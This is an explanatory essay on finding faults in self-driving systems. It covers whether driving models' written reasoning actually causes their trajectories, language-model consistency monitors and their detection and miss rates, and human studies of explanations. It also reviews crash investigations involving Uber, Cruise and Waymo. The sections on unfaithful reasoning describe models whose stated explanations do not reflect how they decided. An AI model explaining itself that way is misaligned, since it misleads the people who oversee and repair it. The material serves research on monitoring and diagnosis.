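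The ordinary model therefore failed even though it had the information and was able to brake. The Motional test car failed similarly when its planner ignored a cyclist that its perception system had detected, but here one network does both jobs. The classifier shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it. All the hazards were artificial, because logs of real driving contain very few cases of a car approaching a stationary obstacle in its lane at speed.

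In another test, the team turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of texts calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the model's planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. This is weaker evidence that the text doesn't affect the plan than it seems, because most plans at that distance already braked almost to a standstill, leaving little for a stronger text to change. The team also acknowledge that turning the vehicle changed the image.

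Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words, often described the stopped vehicle, but it chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the vehicle was there.

### Training the text to matter

Developers have tried to strengthen the link between a model's written reasoning and its driving by rewarding trajectories that match the text. Nvidia trained Alpamayo-1.5 this way, and Nguyen and colleagues credit the training for the text affecting this model three to five times as much as it affects Alpamayo-R1. But they also say that the newer model has a stronger language model and more training data, so the reward may not explain the whole increase.

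Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that rewarding this match is not enough. They distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They compared an Alpamayo model on 200 examples before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The trajectories often improved even when an annotator judged that the text had stayed the same or become worse.

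One definition of a faithful model is a chain in which the scene leads to a description, the description to a justification, the justification to a decision such as "keep lane", and the decision to the trajectory. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, and the model must not be able to restore the original path directly from the images.

Testing this for every training example is impractical, so they trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check whether the parts fit together. It checks five pairs: scene and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. The full check multiplies the results:

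F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

Each R is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so a single mismatch makes F zero. The paper proves that a perfectly faithful model would always score 1 if the checks are perfect. An unfaithful model could also score 1 if it computed its trajectory directly from the images and wrote a text that fit at every step.

Using the critic's scores as a reward improved measured faithfulness by 4% over training for agreement between text and action, and by 18% over training for accurate trajectories alone. The model's driving remained competitive. It also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to images edited to show rare situations, which is useful evidence that it takes more account of the scene. But an edited image can change the text and the trajectory separately, so replacing the text would test more directly whether the training made the text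 a cause of the trajectory.

Rewarding a model when its text matches its trajectory may also make it worse at reasoning about causes. In *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of questions about causes in traffic scenes correctly, compared with 70.6% for a general-purpose model from the family it was built on. The team suspect this reward because it may discourage correct reasoning about unusual situations. That remains a hypothesis, because they compared Alpamayo-1.5 with only two other models, each trained with a different kind of reward, and did not retrain any of the three with another reward.

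### Consistency checks as alarms

A mismatch between text and trajectory can be a useful warning even if the text has no effect on the driving. Yu and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator built from real drives. They first judged the texts alone and found 50 unreliable, 43 of them because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead.

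For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched their texts.

The team then built automatic checks. The simplest, which matched phrases in the text with categories of movement, found nine of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. Language models that compared the text with the trajectory's coordinates did better, but often mistook a bend in the road for a sideways manoeuvre. Adding the car's position relative to its lane improved the results of every language model they tried. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, then found 21 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

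The consistency check was less precise as a safety alarm. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so only 28% of its alarms were for unsafe trajectories. Even a perfect consistency check would have missed the other two unsafe trajectories, because they were consistent with their texts. Two simple monitors that ignored the text, one for unusual images and one for following distance, flagged between none and four of the nine unsafe trajectories.

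On a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware checks flagged 7 to 10, depending on the language model. Five of the 15 trajectories were consistent with their texts.

These results depend on people first removing the unreliable texts. A car would need to do this automatically, because a trajectory that disagrees with a wrong text may be the safer choice. The check would also need to be fast, because Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. One language model took a median of 3.75 seconds to check a plan. A model that gives probabilities instead of writing an answer took about a tenth of a second, but it falsely reported 22 mismatches.

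Waiting for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm made the alarms more likely to be correct. With one small language model, the share of correct alarms rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches found fell from 88% to 60%.

### Reading the text after a fault

Suppose a VLA model brakes hard on a clear road and its text says that it is stopping for a pedestrian. An engineer who finds no pedestrian in the recording knows that the text is wrong, but not whether the error made the car brake. She can test whether it did by rerunning the moment with the same images, motion record and random numbers. She first reinserts the model's own text, which should reproduce the trajectory exactly, as it did in every check by Nguyen and colleagues. Then, in separate runs, she replaces that text with a paraphrase, a shuffled version and an accurate description of the road. If only the accurate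 description removes the braking, the meaning of the original text contributed to the braking.

When testing whether a model's reasoning caused its behavior, the choice of replacement text matters. In CARLA, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck on an empty suburban road in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time. This is strong evidence that the text can control the car, but weaker evidence that the false text had stopped it, since an instruction to accelerate might override a stop that had another cause. Inserting "The road is clear" would have tested the diagnosis better. Even if the false text did stop the car, the fault to repair is whatever led the model to write it, perhaps the unfamiliar simulated images.

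If the car hits a cyclist whom its written reasoning correctly mentioned, the model probably had information about the cyclist, so improving its detection of cyclists may not help. The engineer should test whether the trajectory changes when the cyclist is erased from the images, and whether the generator can produce a braking trajectory when given the cyclist's exact position.

A model may have information about a cyclist even if its text doesn't mention one. In one test by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5's text called for slowing or stopping in 55% of the cases that required it, while a classifier using the model's internal visual representations identified 71%. Together they identified 87%, so each identified some cases that the other missed.

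## Do explanations help people find the fault?

A planner's explanation can be faithful and still not help its reader, so researchers also have to test people. Suppose a safety driver is in Motional's test car when it stops for the cyclist. She may reject a wrong cause by doubting that the planner stopped the car. She may name the right cause by saying that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and a backup system braked. Or she may predict the next failure in time to act, for example by braking early when the car approaches another cyclist at speed.

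Spotting wrong explanations, predicting what the car will do and knowing why it does it are separate abilities. Someone who doubts every explanation will reject all the wrong ones, but also the right ones. A driver who has watched the car stop three times at the same spot can predict the fourth stop without knowing why it happens.

### Doubting the driver's explanation

Kenny and colleagues ran an online study of 120 people, based on the stops on Motional's track, to test whether people would reject a wrong cause. Participants used a 7-point scale to rate their agreement with the safety driver's mistaken belief. The average rating was 5.46 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them.

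The difference is large, at 1.58 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who had the explanations would agree with the driver less than a random person who didn't about 87% of the time. However, the average rating with explanations was 3.37, a little below the scale's midpoint of 4, so people who had them leaned only slightly against the driver's belief on average.

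Kenny and colleagues did not measure whether participants could name the real cause, and an explanation can replace one wrong belief with another. In one event, which they left out of their main results, the trajectory generator had failed and the displayed concept was not the cause, but the explanation still shifted people's ratings. A measure of disagreement with the driver can therefore improve even when the explanation leads people to the wrong component.

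Participants rated only the driver's mistaken beliefs, so an explanation that made them doubt everything would also have scored well. Adding stops where she was right would show whether participants given explanations still agreed with her.

### Choosing a repair for a robot

An experiment with a simulated household robot comes closer to testing whether people can name the right cause. In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) showed 45 non-experts videos of the robot fetching objects. Each person watched three successful runs and then 12 failures. After each failure, they said which action had failed and chose a fix.

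One group received no explanation. A second group was told only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not move its arm to the object. A third group was also told why, such as that the object was too far away. Both explanations helped people identify the failed action. But the group that was also told the reason chose the right repair significantly more often than either of the other groups.

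Identifying the failed action isn't enough to find the fault. In one case, the robot was lost, but the action that failed was the one that picks out objects in the camera image, so repairing the image software would not have fixed the problem.

This is good evidence that a correct reason helps people choose a repair, but weaker evidence that it helps them diagnose the fault, because the researchers knew the cause each time and wrote the explanations themselves. A participant who reads that the object is too far away has little left to work out.

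Das and colleagues then trained a network to write the explanations, and it produced exactly the right one 89.7% of the time. When the robot's motors were at fault, the network described normal progress in 19.6% of cases. The participants never saw these wrong explanations, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the errors.

### Predicting what the car will do

The Rundown reports that the *Nature* version of the CW-Net paper includes two online studies in which people predicted the car's behaviour. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. The other analysed data from 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events in the 99-person study. MIT News calls the improvement significant, but neither account gives its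 size.

Speed and steering information makes a good comparison because people in both conditions have something to read, so any benefit is less likely to come just from having a display.

A harder problem is that a person was driving the car when Motional made the public-road recordings for the 99-person study. If participants had to predict what the car did next, they were predicting a human driver's actions. A concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" could help them just by drawing their attention to the traffic, without improving their mental model of the planner. Recordings of manual driving also contain few mistakes like those of a planner that ignores cyclists, because a careful human driver wouldn't make them.

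The studies also covered few scenarios and one type of planner, and they did not establish whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) measured situation awareness, which is how well people understand what is happening around the car and predict what will happen next. Participants watched 30- to 45-second automated drives online. Those who received explanations had better awareness than those who didn't, but awareness did not differ significantly between the three levels of explanation. The paper suggests that the scenes may have been too short and unrealistic to engage people fully. Participants also had nothing else to do, so they could watch the road the whole time, unlike many people in a real automated car.

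### Taking over without a warning

Predicting a failure helps a safety driver only if she can act in time. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each drove a route with six "silent failures", in which the automated car failed to respond to a hazard and gave no warning. The hazards included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and a car pulling out into the lane.

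The drivers were in four groups of 12. The first group had no extra display. The second saw boxes projected over the road ahead, around the objects the car had supposedly detected. The third saw the car's planned path, and the fourth saw both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on a scale where the average was 5.2. Drivers who also saw the planned path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw only the boxes.

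Drivers took over in about 85% of the events. Those who reported better awareness were more likely to do so, but the type of display had no significant effect after the statistical model accounted for awareness. The displays may still have helped by improving awareness, as Wang, Yan and colleagues argue they do, because this adjustment could hide that benefit. With 12 drivers per display, the study also had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

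A weakness in their argument is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over. A driver who had just braked for a pedestrian might well give herself a higher rating than one who had hit him. A takeover counted as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal past 10% of its travel during the event. The simulator then skipped the rest of the scene, so the study measured whether drivers reacted in time but didn't test whether their reaction would have avoided the collision.

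The drivers did not have to identify the faulty component. The display with both boxes and path could have helped them do so. A hazard without a box suggests a perception fault, while a path through a box suggests a prediction or planning fault. The boxes alone could have misled Motional's driver, because perception had detected the cyclist and the display would have shown the cyclist in a box.

### When the car gives the wrong reason

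In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to wrong explanations when the driving is good. They showed 232 people simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds, with explanations spoken and written on the dashboard. Each person saw nine scenes, and each scene had three versions with identical driving.

In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian, and the accurate version gives that reason. The second version says the car is braking for a cyclist, so the action is right but the reason is wrong. The third says the car is merging right because of a cyclist, so both are wrong. The table gives average ratings out of 10, except in the last row, which gives a yes-or-no choice as a percentage.

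| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

A wrong reason alone halved people's satisfaction with the explanation and lowered their confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving had not changed. When an explanation stated the wrong action, people's confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if that action would have caused an accident.

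The drop in confidence, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues, can be reasonable. If the explanation comes from the planner's own records, calling a pedestrian a "cyclist" suggests that perception has misidentified the pedestrian, which could cause a collision next time. If a separate captioning model wrote the explanation, the mistake reveals nothing about the car. Passengers usually can't tell which kind they are reading.

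The study shows that people notice a wrong reason when it contradicts what they can see. This may have been easier than in a real car, because they also saw each scene with an accurate explanation. The study does not show that people can spot a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as "stopping for the cyclist" in Motional's car.

Kaufman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. The two findings are compatible if people catch the errors they know enough to check. Most adults can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but even an experienced safety driver can't tell by looking through the windscreen which program commanded the brakes. If an explanation names the wrong program, the driver is in much the same position as Cabitza's non-experts.

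### Trust and attention

A fluent explanation could make people trust a car more without making them better at finding its faults. Wang, Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when drivers rated their trust after events in which the car had failed. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust 15.5 points higher than drivers without a display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 20.8 points higher. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Neither display significantly raised drivers' awareness compared with no display.

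People's preferences can also be a misleading guide to which explanations are safest. According to Kaufman and colleagues, a simulator study by Koo and colleagues found that people drove most safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why.

Some researchers write explanations in a way that adds to this risk. Das and colleagues follow earlier work in which an explanation for everyday users justifies an action in ordinary language and need not reveal how the machine made its decision. This did no harm in their experiment because the researchers knew why the robot had failed. In a car with an unknown fault, the same approach could produce a convincing explanation that identifies the wrong component.

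One reply is that higher trust can be justified. A driver who can see the planned path may trust the car more because she expects to notice when it is about to do something dangerous. This would be more convincing if drivers with the path display had clearly taken over more often. The other reply is that fluency alone doesn't persuade people. The wrong explanations in Kaufman and colleagues' study were as fluent as the accurate ones, but people rated them much lower. This reply holds for errors that people can see, so the risk that remains is mostly from errors whose cause is hidden inside the software.

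Reading a display also takes attention away from the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres during a two-second glance. In Wang, Yan and colleagues' simulator, drivers had an average lead time of 1.1 seconds when they took over, so a one-second glance at the wrong moment could use up most of it. CW-Net displays percentages for several concepts, and The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret them. Drivers who saw both boxes and path had low awareness, which also suggests that extra information can hinder them.

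The boxes, however, increased awareness, perhaps because they appeared over the road and drivers didn't have to look down. A test car can also carry a second person to read the concepts while the driver watches the road. Motional's car had an engineer on board to run CW-Net. The second person would still have to warn the driver in time, and the studies described here did not test this arrangement.

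### What safety drivers should report

On Motional's track, the driver blamed something conspicuous near where the car stopped, such as the cyclist, the cone or the pick-up zone. A driver can see objects beside the road but not a rejected trajectory or a braking request from the backup system, so her first explanation will tend to name an object even when the fault is in the software.

Kenny and colleagues mention interviews with four safety drivers and one engineer but do not report the answers. *Explainability in Automated Driving* uses observations in instrumented vehicles and post-drive interviews to describe when people look for explanations and how they use them. That research covers users in general, whose needs may differ from a safety driver's. For example, a safety driver has to decide whether to continue the test after a hard stop, when a passenger may want reassurance.

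A safety driver's report is most useful if it separates what happened from what she thinks caused it. If she writes "Braked hard from 30 km/h beside a cone, and I expected it to continue", an engineer can find the moment in the log and knows what difference to explain. "Braked for the cone" leaves out what she expected and may lead the engineer to start with the perception software. When Minnerup and colleagues traced a complaint through Audi's logs, the engineers found the faulty function even though the complaint was only that the car drove less smoothly than usual, with no cause suggested.

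The driver's suspicion is still worth recording because it can suggest a test. In the cone case, removing the cone was a quick way to check her theory. If she writes down what she suspects before and after looking at the concept display, engineers can also see whether the display changed her mind and whether the change was for the better.

### What engineers can do with an unreliable explanation

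A safety driver mainly needs a short, early indication of what the car is about to do. She can slow down without knowing whether the fault is in the encoder or the reward layer. An engineer needs to know which one is at fault because she will change it. She needs the rejected trajectories and their concept values, the classifier's error rates, the software version, and a record of which system's command the car carried out. She also needs to be able to change a concept value or remove an object and then rerun the planner.

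Kenny told MIT News that real-time explanations let people test the system during deployment and could help an engineer improve it. That is plausible, but none of these experiments involved engineers looking for a fault in a planner. The nine Motional experts took part in a study about anticipating the car's behaviour. A direct test would give engineers recordings of self-driving systems with known faults, provide explanations to only half of the engineers, and compare how often and how quickly each group found the faulty component. Some of the faults should lie outside the planner, and some of the explanations should be wrong.

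An engineer can benefit from an explanation that would be too unreliable for a driver. In an invented example, one of five components is faulty, each is equally likely to be the cause, and testing a component takes half a day. An engineer who tests them in random order needs three tests on average, or a day and a half. Now suppose an explanation names the right component 60% of the time. She tests that component first, and if it is working, she tests the other four in random order. The average falls to two tests:

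0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 2.5) = 2

If the explanation were right only 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing, she would need three tests again. So it saves her time whenever it does better than chance, provided her tests are reliable. A driver who has one second to react can't try a second answer. An engineer who repairs the named component without testing it also loses that chance, and in this example she would repair a working component 40% of the time.

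## What have public investigations found about the causes?

Two US federal agencies investigate what self-driving cars do on public roads. The NTSB determines a "probable cause" and recommends changes. It has no enforcement powers (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). NHTSA regulates vehicles and can press a company to recall them, which for a self-driving car usually means changing its software. An investigation by either agency may not establish which component failed.

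### Tempe, 2018: a delay before the brakes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The local police chief soon told a newspaper that the collision would have been hard for a person or a computer to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

The car's records contradicted this. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at about 44 mph. The perception system first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later settled on "bicycle" for a time. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to forecast her path. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was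 walking across the road, and several times forecast that she would stay where she was.

The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent phantom braking, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact and was still going about 39 mph when the driver took the wheel. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

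A rough calculation shows how much each of the two faults mattered. At 44 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 28 metres, and this one was more than 100 metres away when it detected her, so a correct forecast in the first few seconds would have left plenty of room to stop. If the forecasts had been just as bad but the car had braked fully as soon as it recognised the danger, it would still have hit her, but at about 18 mph, which would have made the collision much less severe.

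The diagnosis of the Uber crash is one of the best documented for a self-driving car, because an independent board had the recorded data. Uber also simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation showed that better software could have avoided the collision, but it didn't isolate the effect of the lost motion history, because the later version contained other changes too.

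The NTSB's statement of probable cause starts with the safety driver, who was looking at her phone instead of the road. It lists Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. This is a defensible judgement about who should have prevented the death, but an engineer who read only that statement would not learn what to repair.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

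On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's first public account did not mention the dragging.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, traced the second movement to the collision-detection software, which had wrongly classified the impact as one from the side. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after certain minor collisions so that they wouldn't block traffic. The taxi therefore pulled over, which was the wrong response to the actual collision.

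The diagnosis is well supported, since it came from recorded data and Cruise gave the same cause when it recalled 950 vehicles. But the collision detector may not have been the only part that needed repair. The taxi could also have stayed still if its rules had required it to rule out a person underneath before moving. Even a better detector will make some mistakes, and such a rule would limit the harm from them.

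### Phoenix, 2023: one pickup, hit twice

In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that the pickup was at an angle to the tow truck, across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane, and that the cars' software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

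Perception had detected the pickup, so the error was in forecasting what it would do. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because two cars running similar software failed in the same way with the same object. However, the second collision doesn't show that prediction was at fault, since a repeated error in perception or planning would also have produced two collisions. The diagnosis of a prediction error comes from Waymo, which had the logs.

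### A school bus and two explanations

Waymo's school-bus incidents are harder to explain. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), describes the car coming out of a side street on the right of the bus. The car passed the arm that swings out from the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, then turned left around the bus and passed the stop arm on the other side.

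*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo first said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and the car could not see its flashing lights or stop sign. That may explain why the car set off, but Waymo's account would also have to explain why it continued past the stop arm.

In December, Waymo gave a different explanation for a wider set of incidents. It appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted for a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's cars have a rule against holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority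 vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

If this is right, perception had worked, since the car had detected the bus and stopped or begun to stop. The fault arose because a new prediction method was combined with an old planning rule, and neither was enough to cause it alone.

Waymo had good evidence to work from. It dates the first known event to 22 September, shortly after the new release had reached most of the fleet. In that event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers noticed such events becoming more frequent and found the behaviour in October. They could have confirmed the diagnosis by rerunning the recorded encounters with the old prediction method and everything else unchanged. Waymo mentions "successful validation" of its repair but doesn't describe any test.

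The mechanism Waymo found may well explain why its cars passed school buses more often, but it may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta "since May". Waymo says the behaviour it describes appeared only with the August release, so that release can't explain a case from May. Waymo also referred to "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that its cars had sometimes done so before.

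Cummings, an outside expert, suspects a broader cause, a move towards end-to-end learning. *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*, a page on a news aggregation site, quotes Cummings as seeing "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Cummings inferred this from how the cars behaved. Waymo's account includes a change to a learned or calculated forecast shortly before the incidents increased, but changing the prediction method is not the same as replacing the whole architecture.

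### The repair as a test

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer ranked making way for a priority vehicle above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

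If the conflict between the two rules was the whole cause, removing it should have ended the incidents. But the Austin Independent School District soon told NHTSA that they had continued. In its letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

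That early evidence was weaker than it looked. Axios reported five incidents in November after Waymo said it had made software updates, but Waymo was still installing them for the first half of the month, so some of the five could have involved cars that didn't have them yet.

Later incidents removed this doubt. Blad reports that on 19 December a Waymo car in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus with its stop arm out. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23 incidents. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four since the November update.

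NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, points out that a query can lead to a demand for another recall but is not a finding that the repair failed.

If incidents continue after a repair, it could be that the diagnosis was wrong, that it was right but the repair was incomplete, or that there were several causes. Engineers with the logs can tell which explanation is correct.

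| What the logs and reruns show | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| In the later incidents, the car again calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle and drove on. | The diagnosis was right, but the repair was incomplete. |
| In the later incidents, the car drove on for some other reason. | There was more than one cause. |
| The earlier incidents still happen when engineers rerun them on the repaired software. | The repair doesn't work, and the diagnosis may be wrong. |
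| The earlier incidents no longer happen on the repaired software, but new ones begin in situations that the old software handled well. | The repair or another part of the update caused a new fault. |

The fact that most of the incidents came after the repair doesn't by itself show that the repair had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. If a fleet illegally passed 10 school buses in the two months before a repair and 15 in the ten months after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.5. A proper rate would also account for the number of cars and how often they met stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had done so. But the total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders can't even compare the monthly rates before and after the repair.

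Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but incidents without a citation wouldn't count, and schools close for part of that period. If the incidents stopped in March and not in November, whatever Waymo changed in between is a better clue to the cause than the November repair. Waymo doesn't say in its statement what it changed.

Even if the incidents had stopped in November, that would not have shown that the repair stopped them, because the same release contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses, any of which might have been responsible. The repair changed the planning rule, and Waymo does not mention correcting the forecasts that triggered it, so the same wrong forecasts could still affect the car's other decisions.

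Waymo's main defence is that its cars are safe. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that no collisions had occurred in these events and that he was confident Waymo's cars did better around school buses than human drivers. He also said that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. A fair comparison would have to account for how many buses each group encountered, and even a result in Waymo's favour wouldn't show why its cars drove on.

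### One word from Michigan

The best-documented of the later incidents points to a cause that the recall diagnosis did not cover. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car about the bus.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the incident happened in daylight and clear weather, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question to the agent, a fourth car passed, and the agent replied. The Waymo car then drove on, and a car behind it followed.

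Video and the record of the exchange establish that the car waited, received a wrong answer and then left. The answer was very likely a cause. Waymo could test this by rerunning the event with the answer "Yes", and again with no answer. If the car drove off both times, it would have passed the bus whatever the agent said.

Even if the agent's answer was decisive, "human error" would be an incomplete diagnosis. The agent may have seen a poor or delayed image, or one captured between flashes of the lights. The question also combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so a "No" doesn't show which part the agent was answering. These possibilities need different fixes, such as a better video link, a clearer question or more training.

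It is also unclear why the car requested help. It had already stopped for the bus on its own, so some part of the software was treating the bus as a reason to wait. If perception was unsure about the lights, the fault began there, and the agent failed to correct it. If perception had detected them correctly, the design allowed a one-word answer from the agent in Michigan to overrule it. A more cautious design would require stronger evidence to drive on than to stay, because an unnecessary wait does much less harm than passing a bus while a child is crossing.

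If the answer caused this incident, the November repair could not have prevented it, because that repair addressed cases where a car decides by itself that it is in the way. NHTSA had already asked about this possibility in a letter of 3 December 2025, when it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria that the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed.

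Two days after the January incident, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not published a comparable account of this incident, so we can't assume that a remote assistant caused it too. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the Austin case as ongoing, and news reports in November 2026 said the board was still investigating. The wait is normal, since the board expected to need 12 to 14 months.

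### Santa Monica: detected at once, but how fast?

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had detected her "immediately" as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

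If that account is accurate, perception and braking both worked well. The remaining question is whether the planner should have chosen a lower speed before she appeared. That question is central to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby.

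NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms the car's speed of 17 mph. The speed limit where it hit the student was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A car accelerating gently would go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance, so these figures do not show that the car had broken the lower limit.

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the speed mattered. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount:

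(impact speed)² = (starting speed)² − 2ad

Here a is the deceleration and d is the distance over which the car brakes. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car that started braking at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The highest starting speed at which the car would have stopped in time is √253, or about 15.9 mph. This assumes the same braking over the same distance, and both measured speeds are approximate. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes take effect, which would leave it more room to stop.

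So the car's speed was probably a cause of the collision, in that a slightly lower speed would have prevented it. Whether 17 mph was too fast is a judgement about how a careful driver behaves. Waymo's comparison with a human driver doesn't help here, because it appears to start the human at the same speed and compares reactions after the child appeared. A driver who had slowed down on seeing the school traffic might have done better than both the car and Waymo's modelled human.

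The two agencies also describe the scene differently, which matters for judging what a careful driver could have expected. NHTSA said the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, drawing on footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras, later reported that five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, and that the child got out of the fifth and ran across between it and the SUV in front. In a queue outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, it is foreseeable that a child will get out of a car, even if no sensor can detect her until she steps into view.

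The NTSB has confirmed the car's speed before impact, the location and the braking, but its preliminary report does not include when the car detected the girl or its speed when it hit her. Waymo is still the only source for those two claims. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

### What outsiders can check

People outside the company found much of the evidence in the school-bus case. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, the districts counted them, and a television report led to the first federal investigation. Such recordings can prove that a car passed a bus, but they can't show whether the car had detected the lights, what it forecast or what a remote assistant told it.

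NHTSA can demand much more. In its December letter, it required Waymo to hand over video of each incident, from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, and video of any remote assistance. It also asked for a synchronised picture of the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, and a short explanation of each decision. If Waymo failed to respond fully, it risked fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

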